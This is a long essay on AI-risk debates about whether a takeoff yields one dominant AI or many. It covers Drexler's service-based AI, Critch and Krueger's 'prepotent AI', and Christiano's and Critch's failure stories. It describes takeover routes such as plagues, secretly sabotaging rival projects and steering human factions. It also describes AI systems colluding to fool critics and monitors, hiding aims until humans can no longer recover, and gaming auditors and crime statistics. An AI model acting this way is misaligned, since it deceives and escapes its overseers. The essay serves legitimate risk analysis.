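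His remark about dropping a chimpanzee-equivalent AI into 2018 suggests one reason it might. The AI would be overwhelming in 2018 because nothing else comes close to it. It would be much less so in a world full of AIs that are almost as good. But those other AIs may all belong to the leading project, in which case they would strengthen its lead.

He was much more explicit about early warning. He wrote that in a slow takeoff, it would become quite obvious well before humanity destroyed itself that AI was going to transform the world, because the effects of weaker systems would be too large to miss. Most people would probably already be "freaking out", and "policy-makers will have time to understand and respond to AI". But he warned that the process would take only a few years and that "we could easily drop the ball unless we prepare in advance". People in this scenario would know that AI is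 powerful, but they might not know what goals any particular AI has.

The AI Impacts survey connected a jump with a single winner more directly. It listed a party gaining a decisive strategic advantage and a single important deployment among the things that discontinuity makes more likely, and added, without giving a reason, "Arguably, the first two require some large discontinuity." Grace was more cautious in her announcement. She thought the world could be taken over without a step change in anything, though this seemed less likely to her, and she left the arguments for another time.

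Readers added to the slow-multipolar scenario. One commenter on Christiano's essay wrote that a sufficiently slow takeoff would produce several competing superintelligences, some probably with bad aims, and that safe AIs would have to be strong enough to compete with them. Christiano agreed that neither kind of takeoff was strictly easier to survive, but he didn't address the claim that there would be several superintelligences. Another commenter admitted that talk of slow takeoff had usually come with a vague sense that ordinary institutions would handle it, and found Christiano's picture of a world already going crazy a useful correction. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* later tried to distinguish discontinuous progress from fast but continuous progress, because people often confused the two.

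A third commenter suggested asking separately how large a lead a team needs for a decisive advantage and how long people have to work out how to give AI safe goals. Each could be measured in calendar time or in doublings of the economy. Christiano agreed that the split was useful. As an example, the commenter imagined a forecaster, Alice, who expects growth to accelerate and large AI projects to benefit from their size. She therefore thinks one team could pull ahead of everyone else, but she also expects its engineers to have plenty of time, measured in doublings, to keep their AI under control.

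## Can gradual progress still produce one winner?

People who expect a continuous takeoff often expect many powers at the end of it. They seldom spell out the reasoning, but it seems to take four steps:

1. A slightly weaker AI exists before each stronger one.
2. The leading project's rivals have that slightly weaker AI.
3. The rivals can therefore resist the leader, and they soon catch up.
4. So no single project gains a decisive strategic advantage.

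*Soft-hard takeoff*, a page of wiki notes, guesses that Christiano was thinking roughly that the runners-up would have AI almost as capable as the leader's, so they could fight back somewhat effectively.

Continuous progress guarantees only the first step. A secret project can improve smoothly while keeping every slightly worse version on its own computers. The second step also requires methods to spread about as fast as people invent them. Whether they do depends on secrecy, trade, theft and how often engineers change jobs, and the shape of the progress curve doesn't determine any of these.

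### An edge in the right place

Kaj Sotala, who worked on AI risk for the Foundational Research Institute, questioned the last two steps. In *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016), he argued that a hard takeoff would be sufficient but isn't necessary to give an AI a decisive advantage. The AI only needs some means of attack that overcomes people's defenses. In his example, an AI gets good enough at biological warfare to release plagues that nobody can stop, though it might be only moderately good at everything else. It then uses drone factories it has bought legally to take over the abandoned buildings.

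He thought a small edge might be enough because attack is often easier than defence. Containing one plague can cost millions of dollars, while making a new variant may be quite easy. But the AI has to keep itself running afterwards, so it can't destroy a civilisation whose power stations it depends on. The lead it needs also depends partly on its goals. An AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi could accept billions of deaths, whereas one whose goal is to make the people now alive happy would need gentler and probably more sophisticated methods.

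In *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, Sotala (2018) called such abilities "crucial capabilities" and gave cyberwarfare and social manipulation as further examples. The book chapter that this post introduces, *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, adds that these capabilities could emerge anywhere on the path from narrow AI to superintelligence. Sotala also defined a lesser lead, a *major* strategic advantage, as one large enough to pose a catastrophic risk to society, meaning ten million or more deaths.

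Two of his example scenarios show why the distinction matters for the number of actors. In one, Google follows an AI adviser's strategy recommendations, which keep turning out well, and grows too powerful for anyone to stop. Code written by the adviser secretly sabotages other people's AI projects until Google dominates the world. In the other, many mediocre AIs each suspect that a better one is coming, so they attack early despite poor odds and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. Each of these AIs has only a major advantage, which any number of AIs can have at the same time.

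The Google scenario produces one winner without requiring a jump in ability. The leader interferes with its rivals and they fall behind, so the diffusion premise fails even if everyone's methods are public.

Caution could make a single winner less likely. Sotala, blogging as xuenay (2016), pointed out that if developers succeed in containing the first AIs, other projects get time to catch up. He thought a takeoff of only a few months made a single AI more likely.

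### A century in a year

Bostrom had compared the leader's head start with the length of the takeoff. In his August 2019 post "Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage", Kokotajlo asked instead how much advantage a head start gives when everything moves faster. He accepted, for the sake of argument, Christiano's picture of a future like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, and still put the chance that one project or AI would be *able* to take over the world at 30 per cent or more.

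He began with war, claiming that several times in the past 300 years the strongest country could have conquered the world of thirty years earlier. A single warship of a new type could sometimes defeat a whole fleet of the old type. If a thirty-year lead was decisive then, a three-year lead would be enough if progress were 10 times faster, and a lead of just under four months would be enough if it were 100 times faster.

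Commenters questioned the military comparison. One argued that the Germany of 1939, sent back to 1910, would have run out of fuel because the world at that time couldn't have supplied its tanks. The same commenter noted that the United States had roughly a thirty-year lead in weapons when it invaded Afghanistan but still suffered a political defeat.

Kokotajlo thought a company could keep such a lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. He expected the leading AI companies to "go quiet" early in the takeoff, using everybody else's published discoveries while keeping their own secret. He didn't expect leaks and spying to speed up nearly as much as research, since the laboratories would still employ people and use much the same internet. He pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project but didn't build a bomb until years after the United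 States.

Suppose that a rival today needs one year to copy whatever the leader has, and that progress then becomes 100 times faster. The value of the lead depends on what happens to copying:

| Copying and spying become | The rival's delay | Worth, at today's pace |
|---|---|---|
| No faster | 1 year | 100 years of progress |
| 10 times faster | About 5 weeks | 10 years of progress |
| 100 times faster | Under 4 days | 1 year of progress |

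If copying speeds up as much as research, the leader is no better off than it is now. If copying doesn't speed up at all, the rival is about a century behind. If copying becomes ten times faster, the lead is worth ten years, which is less than Kokotajlo's thirty-year threshold. In this example, the lead meets that threshold only if copying becomes no more than about three times faster.

It isn't obvious which of these to expect. The commenters, like Bostrom's readers, disagreed about how quickly a rival could start using stolen code, and one suggested that AI would speed this up along with everything else.

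### The price of secrecy

Christiano replied to Kokotajlo in the comments that a project puts itself at a disadvantage by keeping its inventions to itself. AI companies in 2019 could rely on investors' money because they made little that anyone wanted to buy. Once their technology is worth a great deal, a company that sells it can spend the income on computers and other firms' inventions, and will grow faster than one that sells nothing.

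This resembles an older argument by J. Storrs Hall, summarised in Sotala's *Disjunctive AI scenarios* (2017). Hall argued that while one AI improves itself, the rest of the economy improves too, so the AI does better to concentrate on what it is best at and buy everything else.

But trade spreads products more reliably than it spreads methods. Another commenter, Wei Dai, pointed out that Google sells access to its search engine without giving away the algorithms. An AI company could likewise sell its model's answers while keeping the model secret. Kokotajlo added that a government could tax the whole AI industry and put the money into one secret project, which would then grow as fast as the industry did.

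Christiano agreed that a major world power might pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. But he doubted that a company could do it. A project would need a large share of the world's spending to have more computing power than everyone else combined, and he thought such a project would be more like a coalition of states.

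Hall's trading economy could also produce a single winner, which would be the whole community of AIs rather than one machine. To an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than a person, a task that feels like an hour's wait when another AI does it would feel like a month and a half when a person does it. The AIs would therefore come to trade mostly with one another, at least for mental work. Hall imagined such a community growing from the equivalent of 30,000 people to about 5 billion in a decade, doubling roughly every seven months. The community could leave people behind even if no single AI could dominate anyone.

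### The mistake about leads

In January 2021, Kokotajlo recommended against including his own post in a collection of the best posts of 2019. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he wrote that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead: the number of ideas the leader has and its rival lacks, and the time the rival needs to reach the leader's current position. He added that none of the commenters had noticed the mistake.

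He compared two projects that keep all their ideas secret to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. A strong wind blowing on both cars represents discoveries that everyone can use. If the wind provides 90 per cent of the acceleration, the distance between the cars still grows slightly, but the time gap shrinks dramatically.

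His model can be worked through with numbers. Progress is proportional to the ideas a project has. At first the leader has 10 ideas that its rival lacks, and each project gains about 10 a year, so the lead is one year. Later each project has 100 times as many ideas and gains about 1,000 a year. How far apart they are by then depends on the share of new ideas that each project finds for itself and keeps secret:

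| Share found in-house and kept | The leader's extra ideas | The lead in time |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 1 year |
| Half | 100 | About 5 weeks |
| A tenth | About 16 | About 6 days |

(The number of extra ideas grows by 100 raised to the power of the share, so a share of a half gives a factor of 10.)

Kokotajlo had assumed that a one-year lead would remain a one-year lead while research sped up. This is true only if almost no progress is public. If nine tenths of progress is public, keeping the lead is almost as hard as it would have been to turn a three-year lead into a thirty-year lead in the twentieth century. He concluded that his original argument was wrong, and that a lead is harder to keep the more widely a takeoff is spread.

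According to the review, a single winner was still possible if the takeoff was uneven. Kokotajlo thought that a corporation doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably have enough of a lead to win. For example, suppose the corporation finds 300 of the 1,000 new ideas each year, its nearest rival finds 100, both keep theirs secret, and everyone else publishes the other 600. The corporation gains 900 ideas and the rival 700, so each year the rival falls a further 200 ideas behind, which is about three and a half months of progress at its own rate.

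Both calculations assume smooth progress, but the first gives the leader a lead of a few days and the second gives it a lead that keeps growing. They differ in how much of the research the leader does and how much of it becomes public.

### Small groups and large empires

One commenter on the 2019 post considered how much a project would have to grow before it could take over the world. A project that spends a billion dollars a year is about a hundred-thousandth the size of the world economy, so the project would have to double about 17 times to match it in size. On this reasoning, explaining how a project gets a decisive lead would mostly mean explaining how it grew that much.

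Kokotajlo replied with the example of Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico with less than a hundred-thousandth of the region's income and population and ruled it three years later. He developed the example in a 2020 essay and added two other cases, Francisco Pizarro's conquest of the Inca empire and Afonso de Albuquerque's seizure of ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. Afonso usually had about a thousand European soldiers and had completed his plan by 1513. Kokotajlo repeated the argument in a talk that June, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, where he said he was responding to a simplistic model of how military takeovers work.

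According to the essay, none of the three men had overwhelming technology. Steel, horses and gunpowder helped, but people could kill an armoured soldier, and the Ottomans had access to European mercenaries. Kokotajlo gave much of the credit to experience. Pizarro could learn from Cortés's example, while the Incas had never met anyone like Pizarro. The conquerors also relied on local allies, and in his comments Kokotajlo put the native share of Cortés's army at 98 per cent. He suggested that an AI might similarly win by advising one human faction against another, and end up in charge of the winners.

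The main objection, raised by several readers including Matthew Barnett, was that smallpox and other Old World diseases had wrecked the American societies, so the Spaniards defeated empires that had already collapsed. Kokotajlo answered that disease could hardly have reduced an empire's strength by more than 90 per cent, so an opponent once 10,000 times the size of the invading force would still have been 1,000 times its size. But a society that loses most of its people may also lose its chain of command, which would weaken it further. If its strength fell by 99.9 per cent, the same opponent would be only ten times as large, and the victory much less surprising. Disease doesn't explain Afonso's success, though he captured ports and trade routes rather than an empire the size of Mexico.

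Other readers thought the essay understated the importance of technology. One quoted a military historian who put Native American weapons thousands of years behind those of the Old World, and another stressed how long European infantry had taken to learn to withstand cavalry. After reading three histories of the conquests, Kokotajlo said he still stood by his original claims.

The conquests are better evidence of how large a lead a conqueror needs than of how easy that lead is to get. For thousands of years an ocean had kept methods from spreading between Spain and Mexico, while AI laboratories hire one another's staff and read one another's papers. One of Kokotajlo's commenters pointed to Japan, which in the 1850s also faced far better-armed foreigners but, unlike Mexico, had time to adopt their methods. It modernised its army and economy and stayed independent.

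### Four months behind

In "AI 2027", a scenario that Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, a fictional American company called OpenBrain leads a few rivals, including a Chinese project, by months. This lead matters because AI is doing more and more of the research. Chinese spies then steal the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of one of OpenBrain's models. The scenario isn't evidence that events will go this way, but it includes a kind of copying that was discounted in the 2019 argument. A thief who takes the weights gets the finished system at once, along with whatever aims it has.

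The gap between real projects is easier to measure now than it was in 2019. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while the makers of closed models sell only access. In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by three months. In May 2026 it estimated that the gap had averaged four months since January.

This is fairly good evidence for the diffusion premise under present conditions. Within months, companies that give their models away are roughly matching what the leaders had. The estimated lag varies with the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) explains that the lag measures how long open models took to match earlier closed ones. In June 2026 the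 open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on one index, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model already scored 60, and the lag doesn't show how long an open model will take to reach that score.

Epoch's estimate also leaves out models that companies have not released. If a leader uses its best system in-house for six months before selling it, a rival that matches it four months after the release is ten months behind. Some rivals may be catching up by training on the answers that a leader's model gives to customers, a technique called distillation. That would stop working for new models if the leader kept them in-house, as Kokotajlo expected.

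A four-month lag could amount to far more progress during a takeoff than it does now. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), published by Forethought, argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If that took four years, a four-month lag would equal about eight years of progress at the ordinary pace. At 100 times the ordinary pace, it would equal 33 years, slightly more than Kokotajlo's threshold. But if most of the research were public, the lag would shrink to days long before progress became that fast.

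A leader could also have far more power than rivals whose models are only slightly behind. A firm that downloads a model still needs chips and electricity to run it, so a leader with a hundred times as many chips could run a hundred times as many copies of the same system.

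## Services, many systems and many stakeholders, 2019 to 2020

Kokotajlo and his critics argued about how far one project could pull ahead of another, and mostly treated each project's AI as a single system. Eric Drexler, whose proposals for confining superhuman machines Vinge had criticised in 1993, doubted that advanced AI would take that form. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a book-length report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he argued that AI could become superhuman at every task without anyone building a general agent, a single system that pursues its own goals across all kinds of tasks. He called the alternative comprehensive AI services, or CAIS.

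A service is a task that a system performs for a client. Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator might need to know a great deal of chemistry, history and psychology, but its task would still end once it had translated the text. Drexler saw no reason for such a system to pursue goals in the wider world.

### Improvement without a self-improving machine

Drexler's argument about self-improvement takes a few steps:

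1. Suppose that advances in AI make it possible to automate any human task.
2. AI research consists of human tasks, such as designing chips, writing tests and searching for better training methods.
3. Advances in AI therefore make it possible to automate AI research too, one task at a time.
4. Each task that researchers automate speeds up work on the rest.

In Drexler's account, AI technology improves itself, as in Good's loop, without any single system improving itself. For example, one tool finds a better training method, an engineer or another tool uses it to train a better chip designer, and the new chips speed up the next search. Drexler thought agents could be useful products of this process but weren't needed to run it. He also thought that building one agent to do all AI research would be harder than automating the research in pieces and would bring no extra benefit. *The Comprehensive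 AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), a set of workshop slides, summarizes the idea as "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of the 'G' in AGI", meaning that a comprehensive range of services would provide the generality expected of AGI.

The steps include no timescale. Drexler thought basic research could run very fast with little human supervision, because a better algorithm doesn't act on the world until somebody builds it into a product. He warned that familiar dangers, such as criminal use and economic disruption, might arrive sooner than people expected. His picture therefore allows many systems and a fast takeoff together. Hanson had also combined rapid growth with many workers in his economy of emulations, but he based this on trade, while Drexler based his picture on how engineers divide up their work.

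A single owner could still control many systems. Drexler wrote that automated research could stay spread over many groups, but that rapid progress with proprietary tools could also open wide gaps and leave one leader with most of the ability. His example of self-driving cars shows how such a gap could open. Cars can pool their experience, so 100,000 cars that each drive for an hour a day give their maker more than eleven years of driving experience daily, while a rival with 1,000 cars gets about six weeks. The larger maker could gain a decisive lead even if its AI consisted of hundreds of separate services.

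### Could the services collude?

The system that hid its preference for red blocks did so because its goals extended beyond training. A service that handles one text at a time and keeps no memory has much less to gain by hiding anything. Drexler added that developers who optimise a component for speed and cost remove whatever doesn't help with its task, leaving it "no spare time to daydream about world domination". He argued this from engineering practice and did not show that training reliably produces systems whose goals are limited to the task.

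Drexler also considered systems that couldn't be trusted. People might ask one very capable system how to make AI safe and ask others to check the answer, but the checks would be worthless if all the systems secretly pursued the same goal and covered for one another. He thought such collusion was fragile. It is hardest among many different systems that interact only once, can't observe each other, and fail if a single one reveals the plan.

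Drexler says that good engineering already favours the harder conditions. Developers want several competing proposals and a variety of critics. They can use frozen copies with no memory of earlier problems, and give each copy only the information it needs.

The number of critics matters a great deal if they are independent. Suppose each critic has an 80 per cent chance of failing to flag a deceptive answer. The answer then gets past five critics 33 per cent of the time and past twenty about 1 per cent. But if the twenty critics are copies of one model and all react alike, the answer still gets through 80 per cent of the time.

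Some writers feared a worse case, in which superintelligent systems deduce each other's existence and coordinate without communicating. Drexler replied that such systems would also deduce that there were others unlike them, including adversarial judges, and that deception was risky. This reply works only if somebody has built the judges. Drexler was describing what a careful designer could do with a set of question-answering systems, but a market in which fifty firms sell services to one another has no designer.

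### Would services turn into agents?

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that AIs that only give information and leave every action to human approval would be less intelligent and less profitable than AIs that act for themselves. Agents can learn from the results of their own actions and can learn how to learn. If this is right, a firm that uses only tool AIs will lose to one that uses agents. For example, a trader who takes thirty seconds to approve each of her program's suggestions will lose to a rival whose program trades on its own in a thousandth of a second.

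Drexler could accept the trading example. His services include agents, so long as each has a bounded task, and he expected competition to hand fast, tactical decisions to machines. He thought strategic decisions were different, because they allow more time, and a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for people to choose from. Senior people would probably want to keep their authority. This contradicts the slow-multipolar scenario, in which competition gradually takes control away from everyone. But if a general's machines make ten thousand tactical decisions an hour, those decisions may end up determining the strategy too.

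In *Comments on CAIS*, Ngo (2019) agreed that AI services would become superhuman in many ways before any single superhuman AI existed. But he thought that Drexler underestimated how far the services would converge on something like one goal-directed agent, and that CAIS might be a poor model of the stage at which AI becomes really dangerous, even if it described the first stage of AI development correctly. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized Drexler's report, doubted that a collection of services could do whatever a general agent could, because unified agents seemed to him to work better.

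The services might merge if a company tried to coordinate them. For example, a company could use one service to design products, another to set prices and a third to write advertisements. If their work conflicted, the company could add a service to coordinate them and tell it to raise profits over the next five years. The coordinator would then have a long-range goal and control of everything the others can do. Drexler himself wrote that there was "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, that groups of services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it, and that people might deliberately build agents to maximise money. He also expected people to build general agents eventually unless somebody prevented it.

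Drexler hoped that superhuman services would arrive before any dangerous agent, so that people could use the services to design defences, test them in simulated attacks and put them in place in time. The plan's weakness is that it needs a period in which nobody attacks. Drexler argued that general agents offered no compelling value over services, but a general agent might be very valuable to someone who wants to seize power before the defences are ready.

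The objections bear more on whether AI systems would hide their goals than on whether the world would be unipolar or multipolar. If the services inside each of fifty firms merge into an agent, there are still fifty agents, but each may have long-range goals to hide. Later developments in AI also point toward integration. OpenAI published its paper on the language model GPT-2 a month after Drexler's report, and developers have since tended to train one large general model and adapt it to many tasks. Four years after the report, Drexler still thought his abstract model fitted quite well, though language models had taken AI far from anything he had anticipated. The shift to general models makes collusion a greater concern, because a proposer and its critic may now be the same model with different instructions.

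### A danger that needs no single mind

Drexler had separated advanced AI from the single agent. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, did something similar for catastrophe. Their aim was to help researchers think about human extinction, without arguing that AI was likely to cause it, and they reviewed 29 areas of research with this in mind. They avoided the word "superintelligence", because an AI might threaten human survival without being better than people at everything, and used the term "prepotent AI" instead. An AI system or technology is prepotent if deploying it would transform the Earth

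- at least as much as humanity has so far, including through agriculture and industry, and
- in a way that no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse, even if they all agreed to.

They suggested three abilities that might be enough: doing science and engineering better than all human experts together, copying itself faster than people can respond, and persuading nations to give up their resources. A virus illustrates the second, since it can kill a far more intelligent animal just by making copies of itself.

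By "AI system" they meant any collection of automated decision-making units, whether the units cooperate, compete or ignore one another. A decisive strategic advantage has to belong to somebody, but a prepotent technology might consist of a million machines that nobody directs and that have no common goal. The definition also does not specify how fast a system must become prepotent, so this can happen years after people start using it, as its abilities or its role in the economy grow.

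Prepotence doesn't require hidden aims either. Critch and Krueger called a prepotent AI *misaligned* if humans can't survive its effects, and they listed ways in which people might come to deploy one. Developers might fail to recognise how powerful it is or what it will do, fail to coordinate with other teams, or release it knowing that it is dangerous. Humans can survive only within narrow ranges of temperature, air pressure, radiation and so on, and a machine can work outside all of them.

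The words "even if they all agreed to" exclude part of the slow-multipolar scenario. AI isn't yet prepotent if people could switch it off by agreeing to, even if they never agree. Critch and Krueger mentioned a related case, in which people could prevent their extinction at every point but never do. They said it might be very important, but set it aside.

### One or many humans, one or many AIs

Critch and Krueger sorted research into four cases, according to whether one or several humans delegate a task and whether they delegate it to one or several AI systems.

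| Humans | AIs | Example | What might go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | A farmer asks an irrigation system to keep her wheat healthy | It misunderstands her and floods the field |
| One | Many | She adds a second system that sprays against pests | The water washes off the spray, so the sprayer uses more and more |
| Many | One | Ten farmers let one system divide up a reservoir | They want different things, and somebody has to decide whose wishes count |
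| Many | Many | Ten farmers each own a system that pumps from the same underground water | Every system does what its owner wants, and the wells run dry |

Most discussion of AI goals concerned one human and one AI, where the human has to understand the system, instruct it and keep control if it malfunctions. Critch and Krueger thought research might well begin with this case but shouldn't end there, for two reasons. They expected that once one person could delegate a task to one AI, others would copy the capability, and many similar systems would soon be interacting. They also expected that if a technology could threaten everyone, many people and institutions would demand a say in how it was run.

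The example of the ten pumps shows why solving the first case ten times doesn't solve the last. Suppose that pumping an extra load of water earns a pump's owner 3 and lowers the future income of each of the ten farms by 1. A perfectly loyal system pumps the extra load, because its owner gains 3 and loses only 1. The other nine systems do the same, so every farmer ends up with 3 − 10 = −7, when each could have had 0 if none had pumped the extra load. This happens even though no system has misunderstood its owner or hidden anything, and the result is the same whether the wells run dry in thirty years or one night.

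Loyal systems could tell their owners about the problem and help them negotiate a limit on pumping. But each farmer would still do best if the other nine kept to the limit and she didn't, so the farmers would need a way to monitor and enforce it. Critch and Krueger hoped that shared oversight of AI would similarly weaken the incentive for research teams to race. In 2021, Critch wrote stories about economies in which people never reach such agreements.

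The argument assumes that the technology spreads. If one company keeps the best systems to itself, there may be many AIs but only one owner. There would then be no conflict between owners, but most people would lose their influence over what the systems do.

### Failures between systems

David Manheim's *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) classifies failures that involve several systems, and stresses that these can occur even when nobody intends to build conflicting systems. For example, suppose one bookseller's program always charges 1.27 times its rival's price, and the rival's program always charges 0.998 times the first one's. Each rule is harmless against a human competitor, but together they raise the price by about 27 per cent each round, so a £20 book costs more than a million pounds after 46 rounds.

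In 2018, Manheim regarded such failures as a present problem, since companies were already deploying narrow AI widely. But he accepted Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's arguments that a singleton AI was the more important source of existential risk.

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Allan Dafoe and colleagues asked how AI could help people and machines cooperate. They thanked Critch, among others, and had been circulating plans for a workshop on the subject since June 2020, the month Critch's report with Krueger appeared. They grouped the abilities that cooperation needs under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. In the example of the ten farmers, each system would need to work out what the others want, exchange honest figures about the water level and make promises the others can rely on, and some body would need to settle disputes.

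These abilities would also make collusion easier. Drexler wanted AI services to be unable to observe each other or rely on each other to keep secrets. Ten pumping systems that can make binding promises to one another could agree to conserve the water, but they could also agree to mislead the farmers.

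## Failure stories with many AI systems, 2019 to 2021

The ten pumping systems ruin the farms even though each one does what its owner wants. In the best-known stories about many AIs, the systems also have aims that people would reject. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) wrote that failure would probably not look like the stereotyped catastrophe, in which one malicious AI surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He told two other stories, which he called going out "with a whimper" and "with a bang".

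Both stories assume that people are using AI fairly widely before anything goes badly wrong. Christiano thought faster progress made this less likely. If takeoff was fast enough, he expected the same problems to occur inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world. He therefore argued briefly for pairing a slow takeoff with many systems. But his premise is about where people use the systems and leaves open how many firms or states own them.

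### The whimper

Christiano expected machine learning to widen the gap between how well people can pursue goals they can measure and goals they can't, since it makes trial and error far more powerful but only works on measurable goals. For example, a political campaign can test a hundred messages on Bob and keep whichever one makes him most likely to vote for Alice. But it can't use trial and error to find out whether voting for Alice would help create the society Bob wants, because that can't be measured quickly.

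Another of his examples is the difference between reducing reported crimes and preventing crime. Suppose a town has 1,000 burglaries a year and residents report 800 of them. If a police system prevents a tenth of the burglaries, reports fall to 720. If it instead makes the report form so long that half of the people who would have reported a burglary give up, reports fall to 400. Training the system to lower the number of reports will therefore favor the longer form.

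In Christiano's story, people deploy such systems because they get results. Profits rise, complaints fall, and for a while people do get richer. When a measure goes wrong, people notice and improve it. But as the economy becomes more complicated, improving the measures directly becomes too hard for people, so they hand the job to systems that also pursue something measurable. Christiano did not identify a moment when people lose control. Intellectuals disagree about whether things are going well, and the machines' influence looks much like ordinary corporate lobbying.

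The AI systems in this story often deceive people. Police systems hide their failures, and AI advisers manipulate rich investors into thinking that they are changing the world. But none of these systems needs to wait for a chance to attack, because misleading people immediately improves their measured results.

### The bang

Christiano's "bang" scenario added AI systems that seek influence. Like the deceptively aligned systems that Hubinger and his colleagues described the same year, they would score well in training because good scores would help them gain influence.

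Christiano said he didn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he found it very plausible that they would appear by default. He argued that many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, while only a narrow range of goals would match what its makers intend. But training changes systems gradually, so a system might already be doing roughly the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence.

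He also thought influence-seeking would be hard to remove. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to gain influence. Inspectors need to understand more than the systems they inspect do, so people would eventually have to automate the inspectors, and training could make the automated inspectors seek influence too.

In Christiano's scenario, AI systems earn money for their owners and give sensible advice for years. A few fail badly, such as an automated company that disappears with the money. The others behave well because people could still recover from their misbehaviour and replace them. Eventually society depends on automation so heavily that it couldn't recover if many systems failed together, and systems that seek influence then have less reason to cooperate. Christiano expected the breakdown to come during a war, a natural disaster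 or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would go wrong and make the crisis worse, which would lead more systems to go wrong.

Such failures could arrive without much warning. Suppose 1,000 systems run a country's essential services and each has a 1 per cent chance of failing in any year. If the failures are independent, about ten systems fail each year, and there is practically no chance that fifty or more will. But if every system behaves well only as long as people could recover from a failure, there may be no failures for decades and then 1,000 at once. Until then, the country's safety record would look better than if the failures were independent.

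In Christiano's "bang" scenario, AI systems conceal their aims, as in the fast-unipolar scenario, but there are many of them instead of one. A later reviewer of *What failure looks like* described it as the classic treacherous turn, "but piecemeal across Society". Bostrom's AI waits until it is strong enough to overcome all opposition, whereas each of Christiano's systems could be fairly weak, because it only has to wait until people can no longer cope with all of them failing together.

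Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2013 race model, thought Christiano's wording misled readers into thinking that robot armies would not seize control. He argued that by that stage any effective army would be robotic, so AIs in conflict with humanity would have military force that people couldn't overcome. Christiano had also described a bloodless version, in which military leaders issue an order and their automated forces ignore it.

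### The Production Web

On 31 March 2021, Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. It opens with a table that sorts takeoffs by whether they are slow or fast and unipolar or multipolar. Critch wrote stories for both multipolar cases, slow and fast.

In the slow story, the Production Web, competing companies sell software that recommends more profitable decisions to managers. It works so well that it replaces most of the managers, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The automated companies trade with one another faster and faster until they form a network that needs nothing from companies outside it. Their aims amount roughly to maximising production, but their real objectives are encoded in large, opaque networks of parameters tuned to yield productive business practices.

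Because goods are so cheap, nobody can easily show a court that consumers have been harmed. Even the companies' board members can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely appease them. By the time everyone agrees that the companies' aims are dangerous, people depend on the companies' facilities and can't get past the facilities' defences. The companies then use up things that people need and machines don't, such as drinking water and oxygen.

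Critch retold the story twice, and people die out in the same way in every version. In the first retelling, engineers lose their jobs before managers. In the second, banks automate and regulators demand detailed reports. Countries with looser rules attract the automated companies and boom, while stricter countries relax their rules or lose significance.

Critch called this kind of process a robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, because it leads to the same result regardless of who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If somebody distracts one walker, she catches up, and it doesn't matter who is at the front. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to keep one member away. Likewise, Critch thought aligning or shutting down a single AI company might not be enough while the pressure to compete remained.

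The three versions illustrate robustness but aren't evidence for it, since Critch chose every ending. One reader also objected that he assumes markets always make the most efficient change, when large companies can stay inefficient for a long time and customers might refuse to deal with the new companies.

In the fast story, often called the Flash Economy, a company releases open-source bargaining software on day 1. Developers use it to build decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), businesses run by software. Dozens of DAOs exist by day 60, and by day 150 they have deals with almost every major company. They give away houses, run anonymous news sites, and persuade heads of state to give up nuclear weapons, in some cases by sending armed drones to them.

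Three DAOs then start covering the Earth with factories, each of which builds five more a day. At that rate, if the materials lasted, one factory would become about 60 million in ten days. To avoid conflict, the three agree to divide the planet and the space above it into three sectors. In this story, a fast takeoff has several winners because the company gives the software away at the start, which prevents any one project from keeping the gains to itself.

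Critch also told a story in which no system has misaligned aims. Two countries build systems that watch each other's weapons and automatically retaliate against an attack with everything they have. One system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. He thought a slower war would give people more chances to make peace. That is a reason to connect speed with danger even when there is no deception.

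### Everything looks fine

On 7 April 2021, prompted by Critch's post, Christiano published *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, which he had written a few months earlier. An "outer" failure is one where training rewards the wrong thing, rather than one where a system learns some other goal despite being rewarded for the right one. In the story, Christiano assumed a harder alignment problem and a more competent society than he expected.

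AIs run factories, investments and drone fleets. People soon can't follow the details, so they judge the systems by results. At first the systems cheat in ways that people discover. An AI financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and an AI-run factory colludes with its auditors to report fake income. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city as long as the city's communications still report that all is well.

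People fix each of these problems. They penalise a system when someone later uncovers a fraud, and they add satellites, cameras, and auditors who check other auditors. The systems learn to make things look good next year as well as today. This prevents more and more failures, but the systems' goal is still that nobody ever reports a problem. People also train watchdog AIs to warn them, but a watchdog can always produce a frightening story, and people can no longer tell the real warnings from the false ones.

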